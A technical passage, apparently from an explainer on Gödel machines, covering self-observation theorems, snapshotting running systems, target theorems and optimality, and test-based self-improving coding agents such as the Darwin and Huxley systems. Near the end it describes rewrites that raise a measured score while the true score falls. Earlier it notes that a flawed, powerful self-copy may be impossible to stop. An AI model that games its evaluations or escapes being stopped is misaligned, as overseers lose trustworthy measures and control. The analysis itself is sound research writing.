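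Someone who checks the proof later with only A will reject it at the first observation theorem, because that line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines. Running the proof technique again may not help, since, as *The New AI* notes, the same technique can give different proofs at different times. Reading the cells again does not help if they have changed. The checker needs a record of the cells, time and bits for each observation. The checker can then confirm "if O, then φ" independently, but must rely on the record being correct for O.

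The Gödel machine doesn't keep such a record automatically. It resets *proof* and the scratch memory whenever it starts to test a new proof technique, so each technique has to make its own observations and can't read an input that has already been replaced. The solver could save copies of old inputs elsewhere in memory, and Schmidhuber suggests an initial solver that regularly stores limited memories of past events. But reading a copy gives a theorem only about the copy. Suppose the solver saves an input bit in cell 900, and a proof technique later gets the theorem s_{900}(8000000) = '1'. To conclude that the input bit was '1' half a million steps earlier, the machine must also prove that the solver copied the bit correctly and that nothing has overwritten cell 900 since.

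### Reading compared with deriving

A derivation can prove statements about any step, past or future, and about infinitely many cases. A reading gives only the contents of some cells at one step that has already happened. If the machine reads cell 4 of the toy machine a thousand times and finds a 0 each time, it has a thousand theorems. They do not imply that cell 4 will hold a 0 at the next step, but the hardware rules do, because neither of the instruction rules changes cell 4.

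The machine can still derive some values that it can't read. For example, the instruction pointer changes while the reading routine runs, but Schmidhuber points out that the machine can sometimes deduce the pointer's value at a given step by analysing the code it was executing. Other values may be impossible to read or derive.

Reading and deriving also depend on different assumptions. A derivation is reliable only if the hardware axioms and the description of the starting state are accurate. An observation theorem depends instead on the reading routine and the hardware that runs it. When the two disagree because a memory cell is stuck, the reading is right and the derivation is wrong, but the logic doesn't give the reading priority.

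Schmidhuber notes that probabilities make such conflicts less dangerous. Suppose the machine has proved only that an input will arrive during some period with probability above 0.998. If it reads the input cells throughout that period and doesn't find the input, there need not be a contradiction, because either something unlikely has happened or the environment axioms are poor.

On error-prone hardware, observation theorems need probabilities too, but Schmidhuber's state2theorem doesn't attach any. Suppose each reading has at most a one in a billion chance of being wrong. A proof that uses 1,000 readings then has at most a one in a million chance of containing a false one, which may be good enough for most purposes. A machine that makes billions of readings over its life will probably get some wrong, and it would need a way to withdraw them.

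### How observations go wrong

**Wrong time label.** Suppose the toy machine's reading routine reads the cells at step 2, when they hold 1010, but labels the result as step 3. The new theorem s_{1:4}(3) = '1010' contradicts the derived statement s_{1:4}(3) = '0000'. The same mistake with cell 4 alone would still give a true theorem, because the cell holds 0 at both steps. A wrong label therefore produces a false theorem only if the cells' contents differ between the two times, and it produces a contradiction only if the system can also prove the correct value. The system often can't prove the correct value of an input, in which case it stays consistent but has a false theorem about when something happened, and it may then make a bad rewrite because of it.

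A rewrite could introduce this fault. Suppose the routine calculated its label by adding 5,555 to the step at which the call began. If a rewrite then made the routine finish in 3,000 steps but left that number unchanged, the routine would label its theorems with a step 2,555 steps in the future. Most of these theorems would turn out to be true, because most cells don't change often, so the fault would be hard to notice.

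A routine that confuses counting from 0 with counting from 1 might read cells 7 to 10 and report them as cells 6 to 9. Comparing its readings with each other will not expose the error, because they all have the same shift and still agree where they overlap. The readings have to be checked against contents established independently. For example, if a program writes 1001 into cells 6 to 9 and a 0 into cell 10, the faulty routine will return 0010 for cells 6 to 9. A designer should run this sort of test before allowing the routine to write theorems, because afterwards the mismatch is a contradiction inside the system.

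If the machine deletes an observation theorem but keeps what it derived from it, every remaining line is still true. The loss shows only when a checker finds a line with nothing to support it, and the checker can't tell whether that line came from a genuine observation or a stray write. To keep a derived theorem φ usable, the machine can replace it with "if O, then φ", where O is the observation, before deleting the observation theorem. The conditional takes more memory than φ alone, which reduces the memory saved by the deletion.

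## Reading a machine that keeps running

An observation theorem can refer to the right cells and a recent time and still be false, because the cells may change while the machine is reading them. Suppose cells 101 to 116 hold a counter as a 16-bit binary number. The first eight bits are the high byte, which counts 256s, and the last eight are the low byte, which counts units. The counter starts at 1, and the hardware adds 1 to it at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on. The machine reads the high byte first and the low byte five steps later.

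| Step | Counter | Value | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254,998 | 00000000 11111111 | 255 | Takes the high byte, 00000000 |
| 255,000 | 00000001 00000000 | 256 | Still on its way to the low byte |
| 255,003 | 00000001 00000000 | 256 | Takes the low byte, 00000000 |

The reader joins the two bytes and adds this theorem:

s_{101:116}(255003) = '0000000000000000'

The counter has never held 0. From the hardware axioms and the starting value, the machine can prove by induction that the counter at step t is 1 plus the whole part of t/1,000, which gives 256 at step 255,003. The system now has two different values for the same cells at the same step, and from that contradiction it can prove anything. Even without the starting value, a correct observation that the counter held 200 at step 199,500 is enough to produce a contradiction, because under the hardware axioms the counter can't go down until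 it overflows at 65,535.

A new time label would not repair the theorem, since the counter never held 0. Reading the low byte first doesn't help, because the reader would combine a low byte of 255 with a high byte of 1 and get 511, which the counter does not reach until step 510,000.

Testing could easily miss this fault. A change in the low byte alone does no harm, because the result is then correct for the later step. The reading goes wrong only if the high byte changes during those five steps. The high byte changes once in 256,000 steps, so about one reading in 51,200 is false. A test of 1,000 readings will probably find nothing, but a machine that makes a million readings will add about 20 false theorems.

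### Remedies and what they cost

In Schmidhuber's design, state2theorem adds no theorem if the cells might change while it reads them. How often this prevents a reading depends on how precise the check is. A crude check would always reject the counter, because the hardware updates it. A better one would use the fact that the counter changes only at steps that are multiples of 1,000, so a five-step reading is safe from 995 of every 1,000 starting points. But it would have to allow for its own running time and for any other program that might write to those cells. Some cells fail every check. Schmidhuber's example is the reading procedure's own pointers, which change constantly as it works through the string.

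Schmidhuber also suggests that the hardware could copy its fast variables into a reserved part of memory every c cycles. Suppose c is 10,000 and the hardware copies a register at step 250,000. If the machine reads the copy at step 253,000, it can use a hardware axiom linking the copy to the register to prove a theorem about the register's value at step 250,000. The hardware must copy all the bits in a single step, or the copy may mix old and new values.

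The reading must also finish before the next copy replaces this one. In Schmidhuber's example a reading takes 5,555 steps, so the machine has to start less than 4,445 steps after the copy. A larger c leaves more time but makes the information older. The copies may also be unrepresentative. If a program runs a loop of exactly 100 steps, every copy of the instruction pointer shows the same address, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100. The resulting theorems are all true, but the copies never record the other 99 positions.

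The reader can take the high byte, then the low byte, then the high byte again, and accept the result only if the two high bytes match. In the example, it would find 0 the first time and 1 the second, so it would start again and get 256. This works because the high byte of a rising counter doesn't return to an earlier value before the counter overflows.

If cells can return to an earlier value, two matching readings don't prove that the cells ever held those values at the same time. Suppose two cells alternate between 01 and 10 at every step. A reader that takes the left cell at step 1 and the right cell at step 2 gets 00. It gets 00 again at steps 3 and 4, although the cells never held 00. The machine therefore needs a proof about how the cells can change before it can rely on the comparison. If the cells change faster than the reader can read them, the reader may retry forever.

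**Stopping everything else.** If no other program runs during the reading, none can change the cells. On one processor, the scheduler, which divides time between programs, must not switch programs until the reader has finished. The hardware can still change cells such as the counter or the clock. The stopped programs also lose time while the environment keeps changing. For example, a robot keeps rolling if its solver stops for a tenth of a second. A process can't keep reading while it is stopped, so another program has to read it, and that program's own variables keep changing.

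A running machine can copy its whole state and then study the copy for as long as it likes. Ordinary computers already make such copies when a laptop hibernates or a database saves a checkpoint. Blanton (2021) notes in *Global States* that the saved state must be *logically instantaneous*, meaning it must match a single moment even if the saving took much longer. A single system can usually simulate an instantaneous copy, for example by stopping everything else until the copy is complete. A full copy needs as much memory as the original, so a machine that uses more than half its memory has no room for one. Every theorem proved from the copy describes the state at the time of copying, so a proof about the present must also account for everything that has happened since.

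### Cells that the machine can only deduce

The machine can't read its instruction pointer directly, because running the reading routine keeps changing the pointer, but it can sometimes deduce the value. Suppose the reading routine starts at address 4,000 and has no jumps, and the instruction at address 4,010 saves the clock time to memory in a single step. The routine later reads 7,775,555 from that memory location. The pointer must have held 4,010 at step 7,775,555, and by the hardware axiom it held 4,013 three steps later.

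The machine has deduced this from the code and from a stable trace the code left in memory. In Schmidhuber's terms, the pointer's value is sometimes predictable and sometimes "postdictable", meaning the machine can establish it only afterwards.

Other values are lost. Suppose cell 70 holds an input bit that no program has copied, and the reading routine uses cell 70 for one of its own variables. Starting the routine overwrites the bit, which can't then be derived from the axioms if they don't specify the environment's inputs. Schmidhuber compares such limits to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, where measuring a quantity affects it. The comparison is loose, because a routine that kept its variables elsewhere or a device attached from outside could have read cell 70, while no instrument can avoid Heisenberg's limit.

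Losing such a value limits what the machine can prove but adds no false theorem.

### Sleight

Steunebrink built Sleight as a safe place to experiment with programs that inspect and change themselves. It consists of a Scheme compiler and a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer. Code running on the virtual machine can read and change the machine's registers, including all variables and the call stack, which records the calls still in progress. Steunebrink told MIRI in an interview that a process can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine.

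Sleight divides its work into extremely small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, this gives about 50 million chances per second to start an inspection. The alternative would be a fixed schedule. Steunebrink imagines a machine that could change anything, but only at two o'clock every morning, when it gets full access to its own registers.

By default, an inspection in Sleight interrupts the process it inspects, so the state doesn't change while it is being read. At 50 million blocks per second, a one-millisecond inspection delays the process by 50,000 blocks. A program can also interrupt a process, save a pointer to its internal state and resume it immediately. The program can then watch the process change, or even watch its own state change as a result of the watching. The counter problem returns here, because the reader may collect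 different parts of the state at different times.

Sleight uses a stack of saved interpreter states instead of a tower of nested interpreters, which also makes reading easier. A saved state isn't running, so it doesn't change by itself while a program reads it. To move up a level, Sleight takes a saved state off the stack and continues from there, and to move down, it puts its current state on the stack. Steunebrink calls the result a "reflective bungalow". The stack comes from systems of the 1980s, and Steunebrink added the very frequent interruptions.

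### What the implementation papers achieved

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber drew on their experience of building a virtual machine that could run Gödel machine code to refine the original design. They showed that different ways of organising the proof search lead to different machines. Their 2012 chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* specifies a small interpreter for a Gödel machine.

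The state of a running program in this interpreter has two main parts. The *environment* lists the values of its variables, and the *continuation* lists what it still has to do. The interpreter stores both as linked pairs, in the same form as the program's code, so a program can use the ordinary commands for building, reading and changing pairs on its own continuation. The swap-continuation command replaces the current continuation with another and returns the old one. At each step, the interpreter takes the next function off the continuation and runs it. A step took about 20 nanoseconds on an average PC of 2009, which again gives about 50 million chances per second to inspect the state.

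The design also lets the system take a snapshot of a continuation by saving a pointer to it, without copying the list. When the interpreter extends a continuation, it creates new pairs and leaves the old ones unchanged, so the saved pointer still leads to the same list unless a program deliberately overwrites one of its pairs. The environment is less protected, because assigning a new value to a variable overwrites a pair.

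A program can't inspect or change the interpreter's built-in functions, which are written in C++. The chapter argues that the regress of self-modification has to stop somewhere, and that these functions are few, small and fast. This is a sensible place to stop, and it helps anyone writing axioms because the number of memory allocations each built-in function makes is known in advance, and the chapter specifies exactly how programs and numbers are stored in memory. Like any such axioms, these are correct only if the layers underneath, here the C++ code and the processor, work as specified.

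The chapter does not present a working Gödel machine, which Steunebrink and Schmidhuber were still building. In 2013, Steunebrink told MIRI that the problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time was essentially solved. The encoding of Sleight's own rules was still unfinished, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself and has limited time and memory.

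The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that borrows the Gödel machine's name, rewrites its own Python files and tools and keeps the variants that do well in experiments, as The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes. Test scores can support these changes without any theorem about live memory.

### The live system or a copy

Steunebrink distinguishes *in-vivo* inspection, in which a program reads its actual registers, from *ex-vivo* inspection, in which it gets occasional snapshots of them. Reading live registers is likely to change them, while a snapshot stays fixed, which suits automated reasoning and is probably easier to handle. Sleight supports both kinds of inspection.

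The same distinction applies to modification. A program that changes itself in place may disable itself and be unable to recover. A program that makes a modified copy keeps the original, but Steunebrink points out that a flawed and powerful copy may be impossible or unethical to stop. A program could also combine the two by reading its live registers to design a change and then making the change in a copy. Steunebrink thinks different kinds of inspection could lead to very different results, and he regards the question as open. He finds the live versions more interesting, partly because they are difficult and dangerous.

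The snapshot looks like the better choice for a system that turns its readings into theorems. Its main drawback is age, but an old theorem with a correct time label is still true. A live reading is more recent, but it may combine bits that never existed together and so produce a false theorem, which is far worse than an old one.

### Several processors

Processors that share a clock can all record their memory at an agreed step. Without a shared clock, there is no obvious way to record the state of the whole machine at a single moment. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport assume that each process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. They also assume that channels lose no messages and deliver them in order, after an unknown but finite delay.

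Their first example resembles the two-byte counter, but with two processes, p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. If p records its state while it has the token, then sends the token to q, and the channel is recorded while the token is in transit, the combined record shows two tokens. If the channel is recorded before p sends the token and p records its state afterward, the combined record shows none.

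The remedy is a special message called a *marker*, which has no effect on the computation itself. Any process can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there. When a process receives a marker, there are two cases:

- If it has not yet recorded its own state, it does so at once, records that channel as empty, and sends out its own markers.
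- If it has already recorded its state, it records the channel as holding the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

In the token example, p records that it has the token, sends the marker and then sends the token. The marker reaches q first, so q records that it has no token and that the channel is empty. The combined record shows one token, held by p.

Each channel must deliver messages in the order they were sent. If the token could overtake the marker, q would also record having the token, and the snapshot would again contain two. The number of extra messages is modest. Ten processors with a channel in each direction between every pair need 90 markers.

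Even a correct snapshot may record a state that the system was never in. In another of Chandy and Lamport's examples, p starts in state A and q in state C. Then p sends a message M and moves to state B, q sends a message M′ and moves to D, and p receives M′ and returns to A. Before these three events, p records A and sends its marker, but the marker reaches q only after all of them.

| Moment | p | q | Channel from p to q | Channel from q to p |
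|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | C | Empty | Empty |
| After p sends M | B | C | M | Empty |
| After q sends M′ | B | D | M | M′ |
| After p receives M′ | A | D | M | Empty |
| Recorded by the snapshot | A | D | Empty | M′ |

The last row matches none of the others. A state statement that gave it as the machine's state at any step would therefore be false, even though each process's own record was accurate when the process made it.

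Still, the system could have been in the recorded state. If q had sent M′ before p sent M, the system would have passed through this state and still ended up where it did. Chandy and Lamport prove that, for any snapshot, the system can get from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its actual state at the end.

Their proof labels each event "before" or "after" according to whether it happened before or after its process recorded its state. Suppose a "before" event immediately follows an "after" event. The two must belong to different processes. The "before" event also can't be the receipt of a message sent in the "after" event, because the marker would have arrived ahead of that message and made the receiver record its state earlier. The two events can therefore change places without affecting anything else. Repeating this puts all the "before" events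 first, and the state after the last of them is the recorded one.

This is enough to draw sound conclusions about a *stable property*, one that stays true once it becomes true, such as "the computation has finished". If a stable property holds in the recorded state, it also holds at the end of the snapshot. If it does not hold in the recorded state, it did not hold at the start of the snapshot, though it may have become true since.

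Suppose a self-modifying system has replaced its proof checker on every processor. Before erasing the old checker, the system must wait until no processor is using it and no request for it is still in a channel. This condition is a stable property if the new code never calls the old checker. The system can safely erase the old checker once a snapshot shows that the condition holds. Otherwise, the snapshot shows only that the old checker was in use or a request for it was in a channel when the snapshot began, and the system has to take another snapshot.

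To turn either conclusion into a theorem, the system needs axioms about its channels and a proof that every processor follows the marker rules. A rewrite during a snapshot can invalidate that proof, because a processor that has switched to new code may never send its marker.

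## Proving that a rewrite is worth making, and making it in time

A machine can use observation theorems and the hardware axioms to deduce what it will do next. To justify a rewrite, it must also deduce what it would do otherwise and compare the two futures, although at most one of them will happen.

### The target theorem

A proof technique writes a candidate program in its scratch memory and then calls set-switchprog(m, n), which copies cells m to n of that memory into a reserved place named *switchprog*. A single bit, *switchbit*, determines whether the machine will run the program. It starts at 0. In Schmidhuber's design, the target theorem has this form:

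u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ stands for a substitution. The state on the left is the state at step t₁ with switchbit set to 1, and the state on the right is the same except that switchbit is 0.

As an example, take the four-bit toy machine, which holds 1010 at step 2. Let cell 4 serve as the switch bit, let the reward be 1 at each step when the data bit in cell 2 is 1, and let the machine's lifetime end at step 10. With a 0 in cell 4, the data bit is 0 from step 2 on, so the utility is 0. With a 1 in cell 4, the state at step 2 is 1011. The flip rule then applies at every step, so the machine alternates between 1011 and 0111. The data bit is 1 at steps 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the utility is 4. Since 4 > 0, the target theorem for t₁ = 2 is true.

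Writing the comparison with an ordinary "if" could lead the machine to make a bad rewrite. The comparison would say that, for some number c, utility is above c if the bit is 1 at t₁ and at most c if the bit is 0. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and on a deterministic machine the bit has only one value at t₁. Suppose the machine can prove from its own code that it will set the bit to 1, and that the rewrite then gives a utility of 5. With c = 4, the first half is true because 5 > 4, and the second half is true because the bit will not be 0. The machine acts on the theorem and sets the bit, which makes its prediction correct. Every line of the proof is true, even though leaving the software alone might have given a utility of 1,000.

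Substitution avoids this problem. The state with the other bit in it is a definite string, and u has a value for it whether or not the machine ever enters that state. However, the axioms must then cover states that never occur. Schmidhuber's sample hardware axiom is about s(t), the states of the actual run, so a proof about the other branch needs the transition function F stated as a rule for every state.

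### From the theorem to the rewrite

A proof technique calls the instruction check() when it has finished a proof. The instruction works as follows:

1. Test whether the last line of *proof* has the form of a target theorem. Only the number t₁ can vary, so this is a comparison of symbols.
2. Test whether there is enough time to set switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If there isn't, exit.
3. Set switchbit to 1.
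4. Read the clock repeatedly until the time is later than t₁.
5. Hand control to switchprog, which may rewrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

No other instruction can set switchbit or start switchprog. The wait is needed because the theorem is about the state at t₁, so the bit must be 1 at that step. After the wait, the code must also test the bit before handing over control. Otherwise switchprog would start whether the bit was 1 or 0, and the two futures compared in the theorem would be the same. Schmidhuber's description leaves this test implicit.

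A target theorem refers to a program only through s(t₁), which includes the contents of switchprog. The proof therefore has to establish which program switchprog will contain at t₁.

Suppose the searcher starts a proof technique at step 50,000,000. The technique reads the clock and adds a margin of 400,000 steps, so its theorem will be about t₁ = 50,400,000. It can't contain a fixed t₁, because nobody knows in advance when the searcher will run it. Let check() take 20,000 steps to test the form and 1,000 to set the bit.

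| Event | Proof of 300,000 steps | Proof of 390,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proof complete | 50,300,000 | 50,390,000 |
| Form tested | 50,320,000 | 50,410,000 |
| Switch bit | Becomes 1 at 50,321,000 | Stays 0, because t₁ has passed |
| switchprog starts | Just after 50,400,000 | Never |

The second theorem may well be true, but the machine can no longer use it. It can't just replace t₁ with a later step, because the inequality for that step needs its own proof. A better technique would prove the inequality for every step from 50,400,000 to 60,000,000 and choose t₁ only in the last line, so that the machine could still pick a usable step after a slow proof.

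A large margin also delays the proof search, because the searcher only reads the clock while check() waits. If a technique sets t₁ ten million steps ahead, the search stops for that long. The target theorem doesn't include this loss, because both sides of the inequality start at t₁. A designer could limit the loss by making check() reject any t₁ that is too far ahead.

The environment sets deadlines as well. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to optimise its route before leaving, but it may have time to prove that a small rewrite to get it out of the door is at least as good as staying put. It can optimise the route later.

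### The Global Optimality Theorem

All this looks greedy. The machine takes the first rewrite that it can prove better than leaving the software alone, so couldn't it miss a much better one just around the corner? Schmidhuber's answer is this theorem:

The **Global Optimality Theorem** applies to any formalisable utility function and assumes that the formal system is consistent. By this theorem, if the machine runs switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, starting this switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later.

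The proof is short. If the switch bit is 0, the machine keeps its present software, which goes on searching. The right-hand side of the target theorem is therefore the value of continued search, which accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later and the time needed to find them. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine would not have proved it.

For that last step, the system must be sound about target theorems, not just consistent, so its axioms and observation theorems must be true. The utility function must also express what the designer wants, or the machine will pursue the wrong goal optimally.

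In Schmidhuber's sense, a choice is globally optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, remaining time and proof searcher. Suppose rewrite X, which would replace all the software, is worth 100, and rewrite Y is worth 150. If the searcher would find Y quickly enough that the delay reduces that value by only 10, waiting is worth 140, and the target theorem for X is false. If the searcher is slow and the delay reduces the value by 80, waiting is worth only 70, and the machine correctly takes X. Both choices are globally optimal, so a worse searcher lowers the standard. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can justify.

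A machine can sometimes use a crude bound to prove something about the value of continued search without knowing what the search will find. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial solver is AIXI(t,l), a general method by Marcus Hutter that receives no reward during a very long set-up phase. The environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. No later discovery can beat the maximum, so every step of delay is a loss, and a short proof can establish this.

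A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces > with ≥, so the machine makes any change it can prove harmless, and the guarantee weakens from "higher" to "at least as high". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* applies both versions to its own self-improvement program.

Schmidhuber also claims that one such proof covers all later rewrites, because the utility function adds up rewards until the end of the machine's life. If switchprog installs a new searcher that will later make a rewrite that loses 500 units of reward, that loss is already subtracted from the utility of switching now. All levels of self-improvement therefore reduce to one, and the machine doesn't need a second machine to supervise how it improves itself, or a third to supervise the second. The same reasoning protects the goal, since the machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better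 by the old one.

He writes that the change is good for all further changes it affects, which is slightly stronger than what the inequality implies. A new program could make nine good rewrites and one bad one and still do better overall. The proof must also show, at least in outline, what a program that acts on its own proofs will do, and critics object that Löb's theorem prevents this.

Even a sound machine will miss many real improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied about the simplest possible score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. They proved that no test that always halts can accept exactly the real improvements. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that runs the test on itself and outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if it is rejected.

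Requiring a proof, as the Gödel machine does, prevents bad changes but also rules out infinitely many good ones. A program can list every provable improvement by going through the proofs, but no program can list every real improvement, since some are improvements only because the old program never halts. If the proofs missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list them all by adding the missing ones to the provable ones.

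Schmidhuber argues that earlier results of this kind concern infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events. That is fair, but a limited life makes the time the search takes matter more.

### What the search costs

The initial searcher gives each proof technique w a probability. If the language has K instructions and w is l(w) instructions long,

P(w) = K^(−l(w))

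The search goes through phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs each technique w with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and then clears the scratch memory. No valid technique is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the runs in phase i take at most 2ⁱ steps altogether.

If a language has 16 instructions, a technique of ten instructions has P(w) = 16⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, and 1/P(w) is about 1.1 trillion. If the technique needs a million steps, the 524,288 it gets in phase 59 aren't enough, and it finishes in phase 60, when it gets 1,048,576. The phases through 60 take fewer than 2⁶¹ steps in total, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a billion steps per second, the technique alone takes a millisecond, but the search may take up to 73 years.

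Schmidhuber proves that the search has an optimal *order* of complexity. If some technique needs at most f(k) steps for a proof of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is on the order of 1/P(w). It is constant only in that it doesn't grow with k, and a utility function that takes time into account still has to include all 73 years.

He expects the machine to repair this by rewriting its searcher, but the slow searcher has to find that first rewrite. The designer can help a great deal by adding instructions for common routines. Suppose six of the technique's ten instructions form such a routine, and the designer adds a seventeenth instruction that does the same job. The technique shrinks to five instructions, 1/P(w) falls to 17⁵ = 1,419,857, and the search ends in phase 41, within 74 minutes. Adding useful theorems as axioms helps in a similar way. After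 a success, the searcher can also keep the technique that worked and spend half its time on techniques that begin with it.

### Tests in place of proofs

The best-known recent systems named after the Gödel machine don't search for a target theorem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. Their example is a coding agent given an extra testing tool, which may help with one language model and confuse another. A proof would need axioms that predict what a large language model does, and nobody has such axioms.

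Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each of 80 rounds goes like this:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and few existing children.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its own code.
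3. Test the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to 200 tasks.
4. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent.

So the system doesn't require an improvement at each step. Two ancestors of its best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run of about two weeks. The best agent had better editing tools and chose the best of several attempts at a task. The gain carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the run hadn't used. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

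The design rests on the assumption that an agent which is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation for the Darwin system was only 0.285, with agents weighted by their number of tests.

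Their own system scores an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 8 each. The clade's rate is 28 out of 60, or 47%. Agent B passes only 9 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 14, so its clade's rate is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The system will usually extend B, even though A itself scored higher. The choice is partly random, so that clades with few tests are still sometimes picked. The clade-based estimate correlated at 0.778 with the descendants' best score, after the group removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

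The Huxley system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so a poor new agent doesn't use up a long series of tests. It adds an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that a machine that knew the true value of each clade could act exactly as a Gödel machine would. The proof relies on strong assumptions: only the final agent counts, every test is repeatable, each rewrite uses one unit of budget, and proofs use none. These assumptions remove the problem of timing, and the machine no longer has to earn rewards while it searches within a single lifetime, as Schmidhuber's does. The real system has only an estimate of the clade's value, and the theorem doesn't bound how much worse a bad estimate can make its choices.

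In one comparison, both systems started from the same agent, which scored 40%. The Huxley system reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks (34 tasks) and the Darwin system 53.3% (32 tasks), a difference that could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley system used 517 processor hours and the Darwin system used 1,231. With the larger model GPT-5, a Huxley agent scored 57.3% on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, while the best officially checked agent designed by humans scored 56.7%, again a difference of about two tasks.

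Work in 2026 has taken two directions. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the first, giving the agent more evidence for each rewrite. The agent can compare its own runs on two tasks, or compare its run on one task with another branch's agent's run on the same task. When both systems were allowed the same number of tests and the same number of rewrites, this one scored 93.2% on a subset of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and the Huxley method scored 77.9%.

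In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit a step that was fixed in the Darwin system, the one that turns test logs into an instruction for the next rewrite. Their system did about as well as the original on coding, and it also worked on other tasks. When it predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, its accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, although the initial zero came from answers in the wrong format. The original Darwin system stayed at 0 on this task until its designers adapted it by hand. In the main experiments, the program still could not change the choice of parents or the scoring, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

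| System | Test | Model tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified, part | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, full | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, full | GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot, full | Same settings as Darwin | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |
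| Mendel | Polyglot, subset | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The models and starting agents differ, so only the gain within each row means much.

### The lost guarantee

If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected utility over the rest of its life, counting the effects of later rewrites. The systems that rely on tests lack this guarantee. Liu and colleagues state that their method doesn't ensure that an edit is correct or general. In one of their experiments, the agent that the Huxley method had evolved on Polyglot improved on that benchmark but scored 13.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where its ancestor had scored 16.7%.

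Some apparent gains are pure chance. If 80 agents all have a true success rate of 50% and each takes 60 independent tests, the best will score about 65%. The Darwin system's gain is too large to explain this way, and it persisted when the model was changed, but a small gain in a long series of rewrites may be chance. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that a gain on validation data is not enough unless the range of programs the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data.

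*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) recovers part of the guarantee. Its system accepts a change only after a statistical test on fresh data. It sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and divides that limit among all the tests it will ever make. One schedule allows the k-th test an error rate of 5% divided by k(k + 1), which is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth.

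Wu and colleagues give a bound under which about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of confirming a real gain of five percentage points at the first test, rising to about 14,700 at the tenth. Sharper tests may need fewer, but 60 tasks is far below these figures. In 2,000 simulated runs without such a test, a rule that adopted whatever looked better on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one useless or harmful change 76.5% of the time. The test's statistical guarantee covers only the chosen score, whereas the Gödel machine compares whole futures. The guarantee also holds only while the program can't rewrite the part that does the testing.

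A test that perfectly measures the wrong quantity can approve a harmful rewrite at every step. Moser and colleagues construct a case with a time limit where this happens without bad luck or cheating. Suppose there are ten tasks and the first program solves them all, but too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each rewrite makes the program solve one more task within the limit but stop solving another. After five rewrites, it solves five tasks in time and fails the other five. With each rewrite, the measured score rose by one, from 0 to 5, and the true score fell by one, from 10 to 5. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would expose this loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall when the program adapts to the schedule of those checks.

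## Why a system cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same proofs

A target theorem covers everything that happens after a rewrite, including any further rewrites the new program makes based on its own proofs. The old program must therefore establish that these future proofs will be correct, which is much harder than checking an existing proof.

### Three claims about a stored text

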